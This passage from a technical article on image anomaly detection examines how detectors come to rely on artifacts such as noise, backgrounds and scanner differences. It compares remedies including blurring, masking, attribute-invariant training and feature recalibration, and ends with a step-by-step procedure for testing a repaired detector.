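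With Δ = 3 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 85% of anomalies when there is one attribute, about 16% when there are 100, and about 7.5% when there are 1,000. Part of this loss comes from summing the squared deviations. If the score were the largest single deviation, much as PatchCore takes the largest patch distance, the detector would catch about 35% with 100 attributes, still far below the 85% it catches with one.

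They also tested the idea on medical records with eight attributes, where healthy patients were normal and diabetic patients anomalous. They added the attributes one at a time, in order of relevance. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector increased up to the fourth attribute and fell with every one after that. Ordering attributes by relevance presumably requires information about what sets diabetic patients apart, which isn't available to a one-class detector.

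The image results are weaker evidence that richer features do harm. Labelled anomalies would help a classifier with almost any features, so the gap in the table doesn't isolate the effect of richer ones. DINO, which used a larger network and learned without labels, did slightly better on average than the ImageNet network on both face datasets.

A further experiment shows more directly that a detector needs guidance about which attributes matter. Reiss and colleagues labelled the normal images by one attribute and trained the network to distinguish that attribute's values. When the anomaly was an unfamiliar car model, labelling the models raised the AUROC from 87.9% without labels to 96.8%, but labelling the viewing direction instead lowered it to 67.1%.

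*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) turns this into a principle. A successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, so scaling up foundation models is unlikely to produce one detector for every task. The principle doesn't provide a way to find that set, because nobody knows the anomalous attribute in advance. AnomalyDINO's strong results on MVTec AD don't contradict the principle, since most anomalies in that dataset are visible damage against plain backgrounds.

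### Supplying some anomalies

Labelled anomalies replace the uniform distribution q with a better-informed one. They also reduce the drawbacks of rich features, because a network trained on both normal and anomalous examples can learn to ignore attributes that don't separate the two. Ruff and colleagues warn that the anomalies used in training may not represent those that appear later, which applies especially to outlier exposure with unrelated photographs.

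The scratch example shows how this biases a detector. Suppose the labelled defects are mostly scratches, and dents are no more common among them than among good parts. A dented part without scratches then has a ratio of 0.1, the same as the sound part on the blue tray. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns to ignore dents as well as trays. The thresholds that Cools and colleagues tuned without two types of tile defect had a similar bias.

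If the factory photographed its scratched parts on blue trays, labels would also let a detector identify those parts by the tray instead of the scratch, just as a classifier could identify the horse pictures by their watermark.

### Stating the definition in words

A user who knows which attribute matters could simply name it. Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, do this with CLIP, a network that gives images and matching captions similar features. For hair colour, the user supplies captions such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and others with different colours. The method subtracts the captions' features from one another and finds the main directions c₁, c₂ and so on in which they differ. With directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, it keeps only this part of an image's features v:

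v′ = Σₖ (v · cₖ) cₖ.

To ignore an attribute instead, it keeps the remainder, v − v′. The anomaly score then depends on the similarity to the 30 nearest normal images.

In one test, the normal images were red digits from 0 to 4, and the detector had to find digits from 5 to 9 in any colour. In another, the normal images showed waterbirds on water, and the detector had to find land birds on any background. The table gives AUROCs.

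| Method | Coloured digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP features | 92.4% | 82.3% |
| Naming the attribute that matters | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Naming the attribute to ignore | 97.4% | 84.8% |
| Plain features, with normal images in all colours or on both backgrounds | 98.0% | 83.0% |

The captions also named values that only anomalies have, such as "7". When the captions included only the normal values, naming the right attribute gave 96.2% for digits and 94.3% for birds. The gains were much smaller on industrial images. With eight normal images per category, a version of the method raised another CLIP-based detector from 95.7% to 96.5% on MVTec AD and from 88.2% to 88.3% on VisA.

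A detector that accepts a written instruction may not follow it. In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) told detectors to inspect one part of an object, such as the green wire in a cable. The image AUROC was 90.3% when all the normal test images were free of defects, but fell to 66.3% when images with defects elsewhere on the object also counted as normal. Ordinary tests never include such images, so a detector can do well on those tests even if it ignores the instruction. AnomalyGPT, one of the three systems, doesn't use the text in its anomaly map once it has a normal image for comparison.

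Video detectors have the same problem. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that most frames in the usual tests are normal, so a detector can score well even if its ranking hardly changes with the definition of an anomaly. Even if the ranking changes, it may not put the requested event higher. The wording of a definition can also be ambiguous, and *ESOM* (2026) uses a language model to turn it into a table of what counts, what doesn't, and when an event begins and ends.

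Some definitions of an anomaly depend on facts outside the image. *Cerberus* (2025) gives the example of a place where people may cycle by day but not at night, and lets supervisors add such rules in plain language.

### Is the model or the data at fault?

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues attributed Clever Hans effects mainly to the structure of the detectors, because three detectors trained on the same images went wrong in different ways. The shared training images can't explain those differences, but the researchers never varied the images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data matter. They also judged the heatmaps against masks of the true defects, a definition of "anomalous" that the KDE and the autoencoder never received. Some of what they attribute to structure could equally be due to this missing definition.

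In Kauffmann and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the ℓ1 version of D2Neighbors was more sensitive to resizing than the ℓ2 version with the same training images, so the model clearly matters. They also found that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo, while two other networks matched them by the truck. This is less clear evidence of the model's effect, because CLIP learned from captioned images and the other two didn't, so both the data and the training method differed.

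The same paper describes a case where the composition of the data plainly matters. To build a COVID-19 classifier, the researchers combined chest X-rays from two collections. One had only negative cases and supplied 94% of the negative training images, while all the positive cases came from the other. The classifier made no mistakes on test images from the all-negative collection, but it misclassified 10 of the 25 negative images from the mixed collection as positive. Its features came from a network that responded strongly to text printed on the scans, so the model also contributed to these errors. This classifier was trained with labels, but scanner differences in medical anomaly detection show that the composition of the data also matters without labels.

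The wood grain and the blue tray suggest how to reconcile the two accounts. A pixel distance counts differences in grain toward the anomaly score even though the training boards show many grain patterns. That error is mostly due to the model. The training photographs include no blue trays, and adding a few might fix that problem.

An experiment could separate the causes by varying both. Researchers would photograph the same parts on both trays and build three training sets of equal size, with 0%, 5% and 50% blue trays. They would train several detectors on each set. For testing, they would photograph new parts on both trays, before and after scratching them, and compare two effects:

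- tray effect = s(sound, blue) − s(sound, grey);
- scratch effect = s(scratched, grey) − s(sound, grey).

If the training data are the main cause of the tray effect, it should fall close to zero in every detector once blue trays are common in training. If the detector's structure is the main cause, the effect should stay large in some detectors even when 50% of the training images show blue trays. A detector in which the effect fades with only 5% would show that structure determines how much data is enough. Repeating the test with a feature that never repeats exactly, such as grain, would show whether the answer depends on the artifact.

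The table from Yun and colleagues comes closest to this experiment. For the coloured digits, adding normal images in the missing colours worked almost as well as changing the features. For the birds, adding normal images raised the AUROC by only 0.7 points, while changing the features raised it by 13.3. This suggests that the features were at fault, but the collection has few waterbirds on land, so the added images may have been too few to test properly whether missing data was the cause.

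## Reducing a detector's reliance on artifacts

An engineer who knows that fine noise raises the anomaly scores can filter the noise out. One who knows only that the pictures come from three cameras can label each picture with its camera and train the detector to ignore differences between cameras. An engineer who knows neither can only make general changes to the detector, which may or may not help. The evidence that these fixes work also gets weaker in this order, because researchers need to know what an artifact is to test directly whether a detector still responds to it.

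### Blurring away fine noise

After finding that D2Neighbors relied on high frequencies, Kauffmann and colleagues put a blur layer in front of it. The layer replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 11 by 11 pixels around it. They added it before training, so the detector only received blurred images. The table gives F1 scores from the 2024 preprint, averaged over the same five MVTec AD categories, before and after the resizing method changed.

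| Detector | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

The blur takes little computation but requires retraining the detector. Accuracy did not improve in every case. With the original resizing method, PatchCore's F1 score on wood fell from 0.98 to 0.95.

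These results show less reliance on high frequencies, since the detectors stayed accurate when those frequencies changed. But blurring almost guarantees this stability, because a blurred image looks nearly the same whichever resizing method came first. The results are not evidence of less reliance on other artifacts, such as gradual changes in brightness, which blurring does not remove.

Blurring also weakens thin defects. The next table shows the share of a squared distance that remains after blurring with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a common setting for this size.

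| Difference from the normal image | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| Independent noise at every pixel | 2% |
| Line one pixel wide | 14% |
| Stain of 20 by 20 pixels | 79% |
| Slow change in brightness | nearly 100% |

Blurring reduces a hairline crack's contribution to the anomaly score by a smaller proportion than it reduces the noise's, so it helps if only noise hides the crack. But it can make cracks harder to detect if the lighting also varies. Suppose noise adds 500 to every image's score, a crack adds 100, and uneven lighting adds 0 to 30. Good parts score 500 to 530 and cracked ones 600 to 630, so a threshold can separate them. If blurring cuts the noise's contribution to 10 and the crack's to 14 but leaves the lighting's unchanged, good parts score 10 to 40 and cracked ones 24 to 54. A threshold that passes every good part will then miss about half of the cracks.

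On MVTec AD, the blur did not hide the bent bristles of the toothbrushes. PatchCore's F1 score on the toothbrushes was 1.00 before the resizing change and 0.98 after it. But the dataset contains few very small defects, so a factory that looks for hairline cracks should test the blur on them.

The same paper shows that a repair can remove too much. CLIP's features responded strongly to text, so Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the feature maps in an early layer that responded to it most. They then trained a classifier on the remaining features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Before any deletion, adding a logo to every test picture lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. With five feature maps deleted, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. With 20 deleted, it was 81.2% with or without the logo, so the logo no longer affected accuracy, but the classifier had become worse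 at recognising trucks.

### Masking the background and controlling the camera

A foreground mask removes background patches from the score. The evidence for its effect is fairly direct, because researchers can turn the mask on and off without changing anything else. Wang's mask raised AUROC by 3.8 points on macaroni, while the mask used by Diaz-Bone and colleagues raised it by only 0.2 points on MVTec AD, which has plain backgrounds.

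The main drawback of masking is that a wrong mask can delete a defect. If a piece has broken off a pill, software that outlines the pill in the new image will treat the gap as background. Using the outline of a normal pill instead avoids this, but only if every pill lies in the same position. Masking also can't help with wood grain, because the grain is part of the product.

Standardised acquisition means using the same lamp, exposure, camera position and resizing software for training and inspection. It prevents artifacts from changing but doesn't make the detector less sensitive to them, so an ageing lamp can still raise the scores. A hospital also can't apply it to scans another hospital has already taken.

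When conditions have to change, a few new normal images may be enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, tested this on RobustAD, a set of photographs of real objects under controlled changes of acquisition conditions. Their detectors compared each image's features with those of stored normal images. For every condition that had cost a detector at least five points of AUROC, they rebuilt its store using 16 normal images from that condition. They then calculated the recovered share,

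φ = (AUROC after rebuilding − AUROC before) / (original AUROC − AUROC before).

| Feature network | Average loss (points) | Median share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 95% |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 93% |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 99% |
| WideResNet-50 | 41.2 | 93% |

The original detectors also received 16 extra images from the old conditions, so the larger number of stored images doesn't explain the gain. The features evidently still distinguished defects from good parts, but the stored examples of "normal" were out of date. This remedy takes little work wherever someone can confirm that 16 parts are good. Accuracy improved under the new conditions, but this doesn't show that the detector ignores lighting, and another new lamp could cause the same loss.

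### Telling the detector which attribute to ignore

*Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) lets the user name an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, such as the camera or the direction an object faces. Each normal training image needs a label for this attribute, but the user doesn't have to know what future anomalies will look like.

Suppose the training set contains photographs and sketches of shoes, and the difference between the two shouldn't affect the anomaly score. A contrastive loss pushes the features of images within each group apart, so that each group spreads over the whole feature space. If both groups fill it in the same way, an image's position can't be used to tell which group it belongs to. A second network has to reconstruct each image from its features and a label, "photograph" or "sketch". The features therefore don't need to contain the label, but they must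 contain the other information needed to reconstruct the image. The anomaly score then depends on how similar an image is to the nearest normal image.

Even if photographs and sketches are spread equally across the feature space, a photographed boot could end up with the same features as a sketched sandal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that in practice images of the same kind of object often do get similar features.

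*Red PANDA*'s evaluation is useful because it measures reliance on the attribute separately from accuracy. It leaves some harmless combinations out of the training set, such as one car model seen from one angle, and measures how often these unfamiliar but normal images get higher anomaly scores than familiar ones. A detector that ignores the attribute should get 50%. The table compares *Red PANDA* with a nearest-neighbour detector that uses unmodified ImageNet features.

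| Dataset and ignored attribute | AUROC for real anomalies | AUROC for harmless combinations (ideal 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, viewing angle | 94.6% → 98.5% | 56.4% → 50.6% |
| SmallNORB, viewing angle | 90.8% → 95.3% | 81.9% → 58.1% |
| Edges2Shoes, photograph or sketch | 50.0% → 78.1% | 63.1% → 71.1% |

On the first two datasets, accuracy rose and the detector relied less on the viewing angle. On the shoes, accuracy rose by 28 points, but the detector treated harmless combinations as more unusual than before. Judged by the ordinary AUROC alone, the remedy would have seemed to work best on the shoes.

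Conversely, another detector, MeanShifted, got 94.8% for real anomalies on SmallNORB, almost the same as *Red PANDA*, but 87.0% for harmless combinations. Neither number is enough alone, since a detector that responds to nothing would get a perfect 50% for harmless combinations.

Labeling can take little manual work, as CLIP sorted the photographs from the sketches with 99.97% accuracy. But the tests used small images, many of them synthetic, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the groups need fairly similar contents. If one camera photographs only screws and another only nuts, removing information about the camera from the features also removes information about the product. The detector will also miss defects in the ignored attribute itself, such as a part facing the wrong way when orientation is ignored.

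### Training across several environments

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, used a similar idea that works with many existing detectors. They divide the normal images into environments, for example by hospital, and add a penalty to the training loss if the features differ between environments. The penalty measures the difference between two sets of features, a and b, by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is

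MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b),

where k is a similarity such as the Gaussian kernel. If images from two hospitals are as similar to each other as images within each hospital are, the result is zero.

The penalty is also zero if the network gives every image the same features, because all the similarities are then 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Such a detector would ignore tumours as well as the hospital. Carvalho and colleagues therefore had to balance the penalty against the detector's usual loss. Performance rose and then fell as they increased the penalty's weight.

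Adding the penalty to six detectors, including *Red PANDA*, raised their AUROC for finding tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue by 2% to 8%. The detectors were trained on images from two or three hospitals and tested on images from the others. In another test, waterbirds were normal and land birds anomalous. The training set had 3,498 waterbirds on land and only 184 on water, and all the test pictures showed water. The gains ranged from 5% to 15%.

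The bird result is weaker evidence than it looks that the detector relies less on the background. If every test picture has a water background, a detector could add 10 to the score of any picture with water without changing the AUROC. A threshold set on land pictures would then reject waterbirds on water. Comparing the scores of the same bird on both backgrounds would show whether the detector still relies on the background.

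### Needing fewer labels

Later methods need less information from the user. The method in *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (Qu, Fu and Fan, 2025) needs only the number of backgrounds in the training set, not a label for each image. Its network splits each image's features into a subject part and a background part. Training discourages shared information between the two parts, groups the background parts into the given number of clusters, and requires both parts together to reproduce the image. A kernel density estimator (KDE) then scores only the subject part.

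The detector was trained on handwritten digits with blue, yellow and white backgrounds, with nine digits treated as normal and the tenth as novel. On an unfamiliar green background, its average AUROC was 82.3%, against 69.4% for the best competitor. On pictures of kitchen utensils from varied sources, it was 70.0% against 61.1%. The method therefore handles unfamiliar backgrounds better than its competitors, but an AUROC of 70% is far too low for most uses. It also assumes that the number of backgrounds differs from the number of natural groups among the subjects. With three scanners and three types of patient, for example, the part of the model meant to represent the background and the part meant to represent the subject could swap roles, and the detector would then score differences between scanners instead of differences between patients.

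Cao and colleagues instead simulate artifacts by changing the brightness, contrast, colour and background of normal training images, and record the directions in which the features shift. New lighting shifts the features of nearly every patch in these directions, while a defect shifts only those of the patches it covers. For each direction, their method takes the median shift over all the patches. If this median is twice its usual level in training, the method halves every patch's shift in that direction.

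No retraining of the detector is necessary at this stage, but the engineer has to guess which changes to simulate. A new viewpoint passes through uncorrected. A defect that covers more than half of the image, such as a part painted the wrong colour, may look like a lighting change, and the method will suppress it. When a few normal images from the new setup are available, a second step shifts the features back towards the old normal average. It multiplies this shift by a weight of roughly

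w = 1 − (expected sampling noise / observed squared shift),

with negative values set to zero. If the squared shift is 10 and chance differences between the few images would explain 4, the weight is 0.6.

*Renormaly* reports the best accuracy so far on RobustAD and on the engine blade photographs of AeBAD. Both datasets include deliberate changes in acquisition conditions, so the higher accuracy suggests that such changes affect the scores less, though accuracy is an indirect measure of this.

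### Averaging detectors with different faults

When nobody knows the artifact, one option is to combine detectors that go wrong in different ways. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the scores of their KDE, autoencoder and deep one-class model:

s(x) = ⅓ [s_KDE(x) + s_auto(x) + s_deep(x)].

Kauffmann and colleagues rescaled each detector's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training images before combining them. On MVTec AD, the combined detector had a lower average AUROC than the deep model, but its heatmaps overlapped the true defects more often. They ranked the combined detector first on the two criteria together. The AUROC comparison slightly favors the deep model, because they had tuned it on some anomalous images.

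Wider overlap is evidence that more of the right pixels contribute to the score, but artifacts may still contribute too. Suppose a wood panel gets a rescaled score of 6 from the KDE, entirely because of the grain, and scores of 1 and 2 from the other two detectors, entirely because of the holes. The average is 3, and the grain still accounts for two thirds of it. Kauffmann and colleagues compare the average to a logical "or", because a very high score from any one detector can raise the alarm. This helps to catch defects that two of the three detectors miss, but an artifact that affects only one detector can also raise the alarm. The benefit is therefore uncertain, and the user has to train and run three models to get it.

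### Training on synthetic defects

Training on synthetic defects can reduce a detector's reliance on artifacts if each damaged image is paired with its undamaged original. If a program pastes a scratch onto a picture of a wood panel, both versions have the same grain, so training rewards the model for responding to the scratch. Real defective parts may have been photographed with a different camera or on a different tray from the normal ones, and the model could learn those differences instead.

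However, pasting in a scratch also introduces an artifact, since the model may learn to recognise the edges of the pasted region. A useful control is to paste a piece of undamaged wood onto another undamaged panel in the same way. If this raises the score as much as a pasted scratch does, the detector is responding to the pasting.

Results from training on synthetic defects are mixed so far. Luo and colleagues write that DRAEM, which learns to repair synthetic defects made from everyday photographs, works well with one model per product but loses much accuracy when one model has to cover many products. GLASS, which also learns from synthetic defects, performed poorly under new conditions in the engine blade photographs. Efe and Temizel's classifier, trained on edited pictures, performed almost as well when they darkened or shrank the images. None of these results isolates the effect of synthetic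 defects on artifact reliance. That would require training the same model with and without them and comparing how the two versions respond to a known artifact.

### Stopping a model from copying

ShortcutBreaker, by Tang and colleagues, is designed to prevent the identity shortcut through two changes to the network that reconstructs an image's features. It uses a low-rank bottleneck that compresses each patch's features to a quarter of their length, expands them again and randomly drops some values. It also replaces the attention layers with a frequency filter.

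The filter transforms the grid of patch features into waves, multiplies each wave by a learned number and transforms the result back. This is equivalent to replacing each patch with a weighted sum of patches:

yᵢ = Σⱼ kⱼ xᵢ₋ⱼ, with k₀ = 0.

Setting k₀ to zero prevents the filter from copying a patch directly to its own position. Suppose every patch in a row has the value 1 except for a defective one with the value 5, and the filter replaces each patch with the average of its two neighbours. The defective patch becomes 1, an error of 4. The patches on either side of it become 3, an error of 2, so the defect also raises the error of defect-free patches.

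The filter works on differences between neighbouring patches of features, not on pixel noise, so it has little in common with the blur layer despite its name.

On Real-IAD, adding the filter to the bottleneck raised the image AUROC from 88.7% to 90.8%, but using the filter without the bottleneck raised it by only 0.6 points. The complete model needs about 17% less computation than Dinomaly, a similar detector, but considerably more than some smaller detectors.

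These results are evidence of better accuracy and a wider gap between the scores of normal and defective images, but they don't show that artifacts contribute less to the scores. A model that can't copy a scratch may also fail to copy a harmless speck of dust, and both will then raise the score. Tang and colleagues note that the bottleneck moderately raised the scores of normal images. Hoang and colleagues add that a compressed code can still keep a shortcut if the shortcut is the most compact information that serves the training objective.

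### A procedure for repairing a detector

1. **Explain some scores.** Calculate how much of the score comes from inside the defect, and compute heatmaps for several normal images as well. A feature that lights up in both groups may be part of every score.
2. **State a hypothesis that could be wrong.** For the wood panel with holes, it might be that the grain alone is enough to push the score over the threshold.
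3. **Change the image.** Fill the holes but keep the grain, then fade the grain but keep the holes. If the first version still triggers an alarm, the hypothesis survives. Making an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the panel shows how much the editing itself affects the score.
4. **Repair the detector.** Choose the most specific remedy that the available knowledge allows, and set a new threshold using normal images that played no part in training.
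5. **Test it on new images.** Repeat the edits from step 3 on other panels. Then photograph good and defective parts with a lamp, camera or resizing method that had no role in choosing the repair. Measure missed defects separately for the finest ones, at the same false alarm rate as before the repair.

The last test needs enough fine defects to put a useful limit on the miss rate. If the repaired detector catches all 29 defects in a random sample, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of such defects. If the sample has only ten defects and the detector catches them all, the limit is about 26%.

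Rerunning the original heatmap method can't replace step 5, because the heatmap can improve while the detector gets worse. In the crack example, the crack supplied about 16% of an average defective part's score before blurring and 36% afterwards. The new heatmap would look better because blurring had removed nearly all the noise, but the detector would have started missing half of the cracks.

Some repairs also make the heatmap look right even if the score still doesn't depend on the defect. A background mask sets the background's contribution to zero, and a blur layer leaves few high frequencies to highlight. If the engineer tries ten repairs and keeps the one with the best heatmaps on the same 20 images, part of the improvement will be luck. After a repair, the heatmap is still useful for finding the next artifact, preferably on images the engineer hasn't examined.
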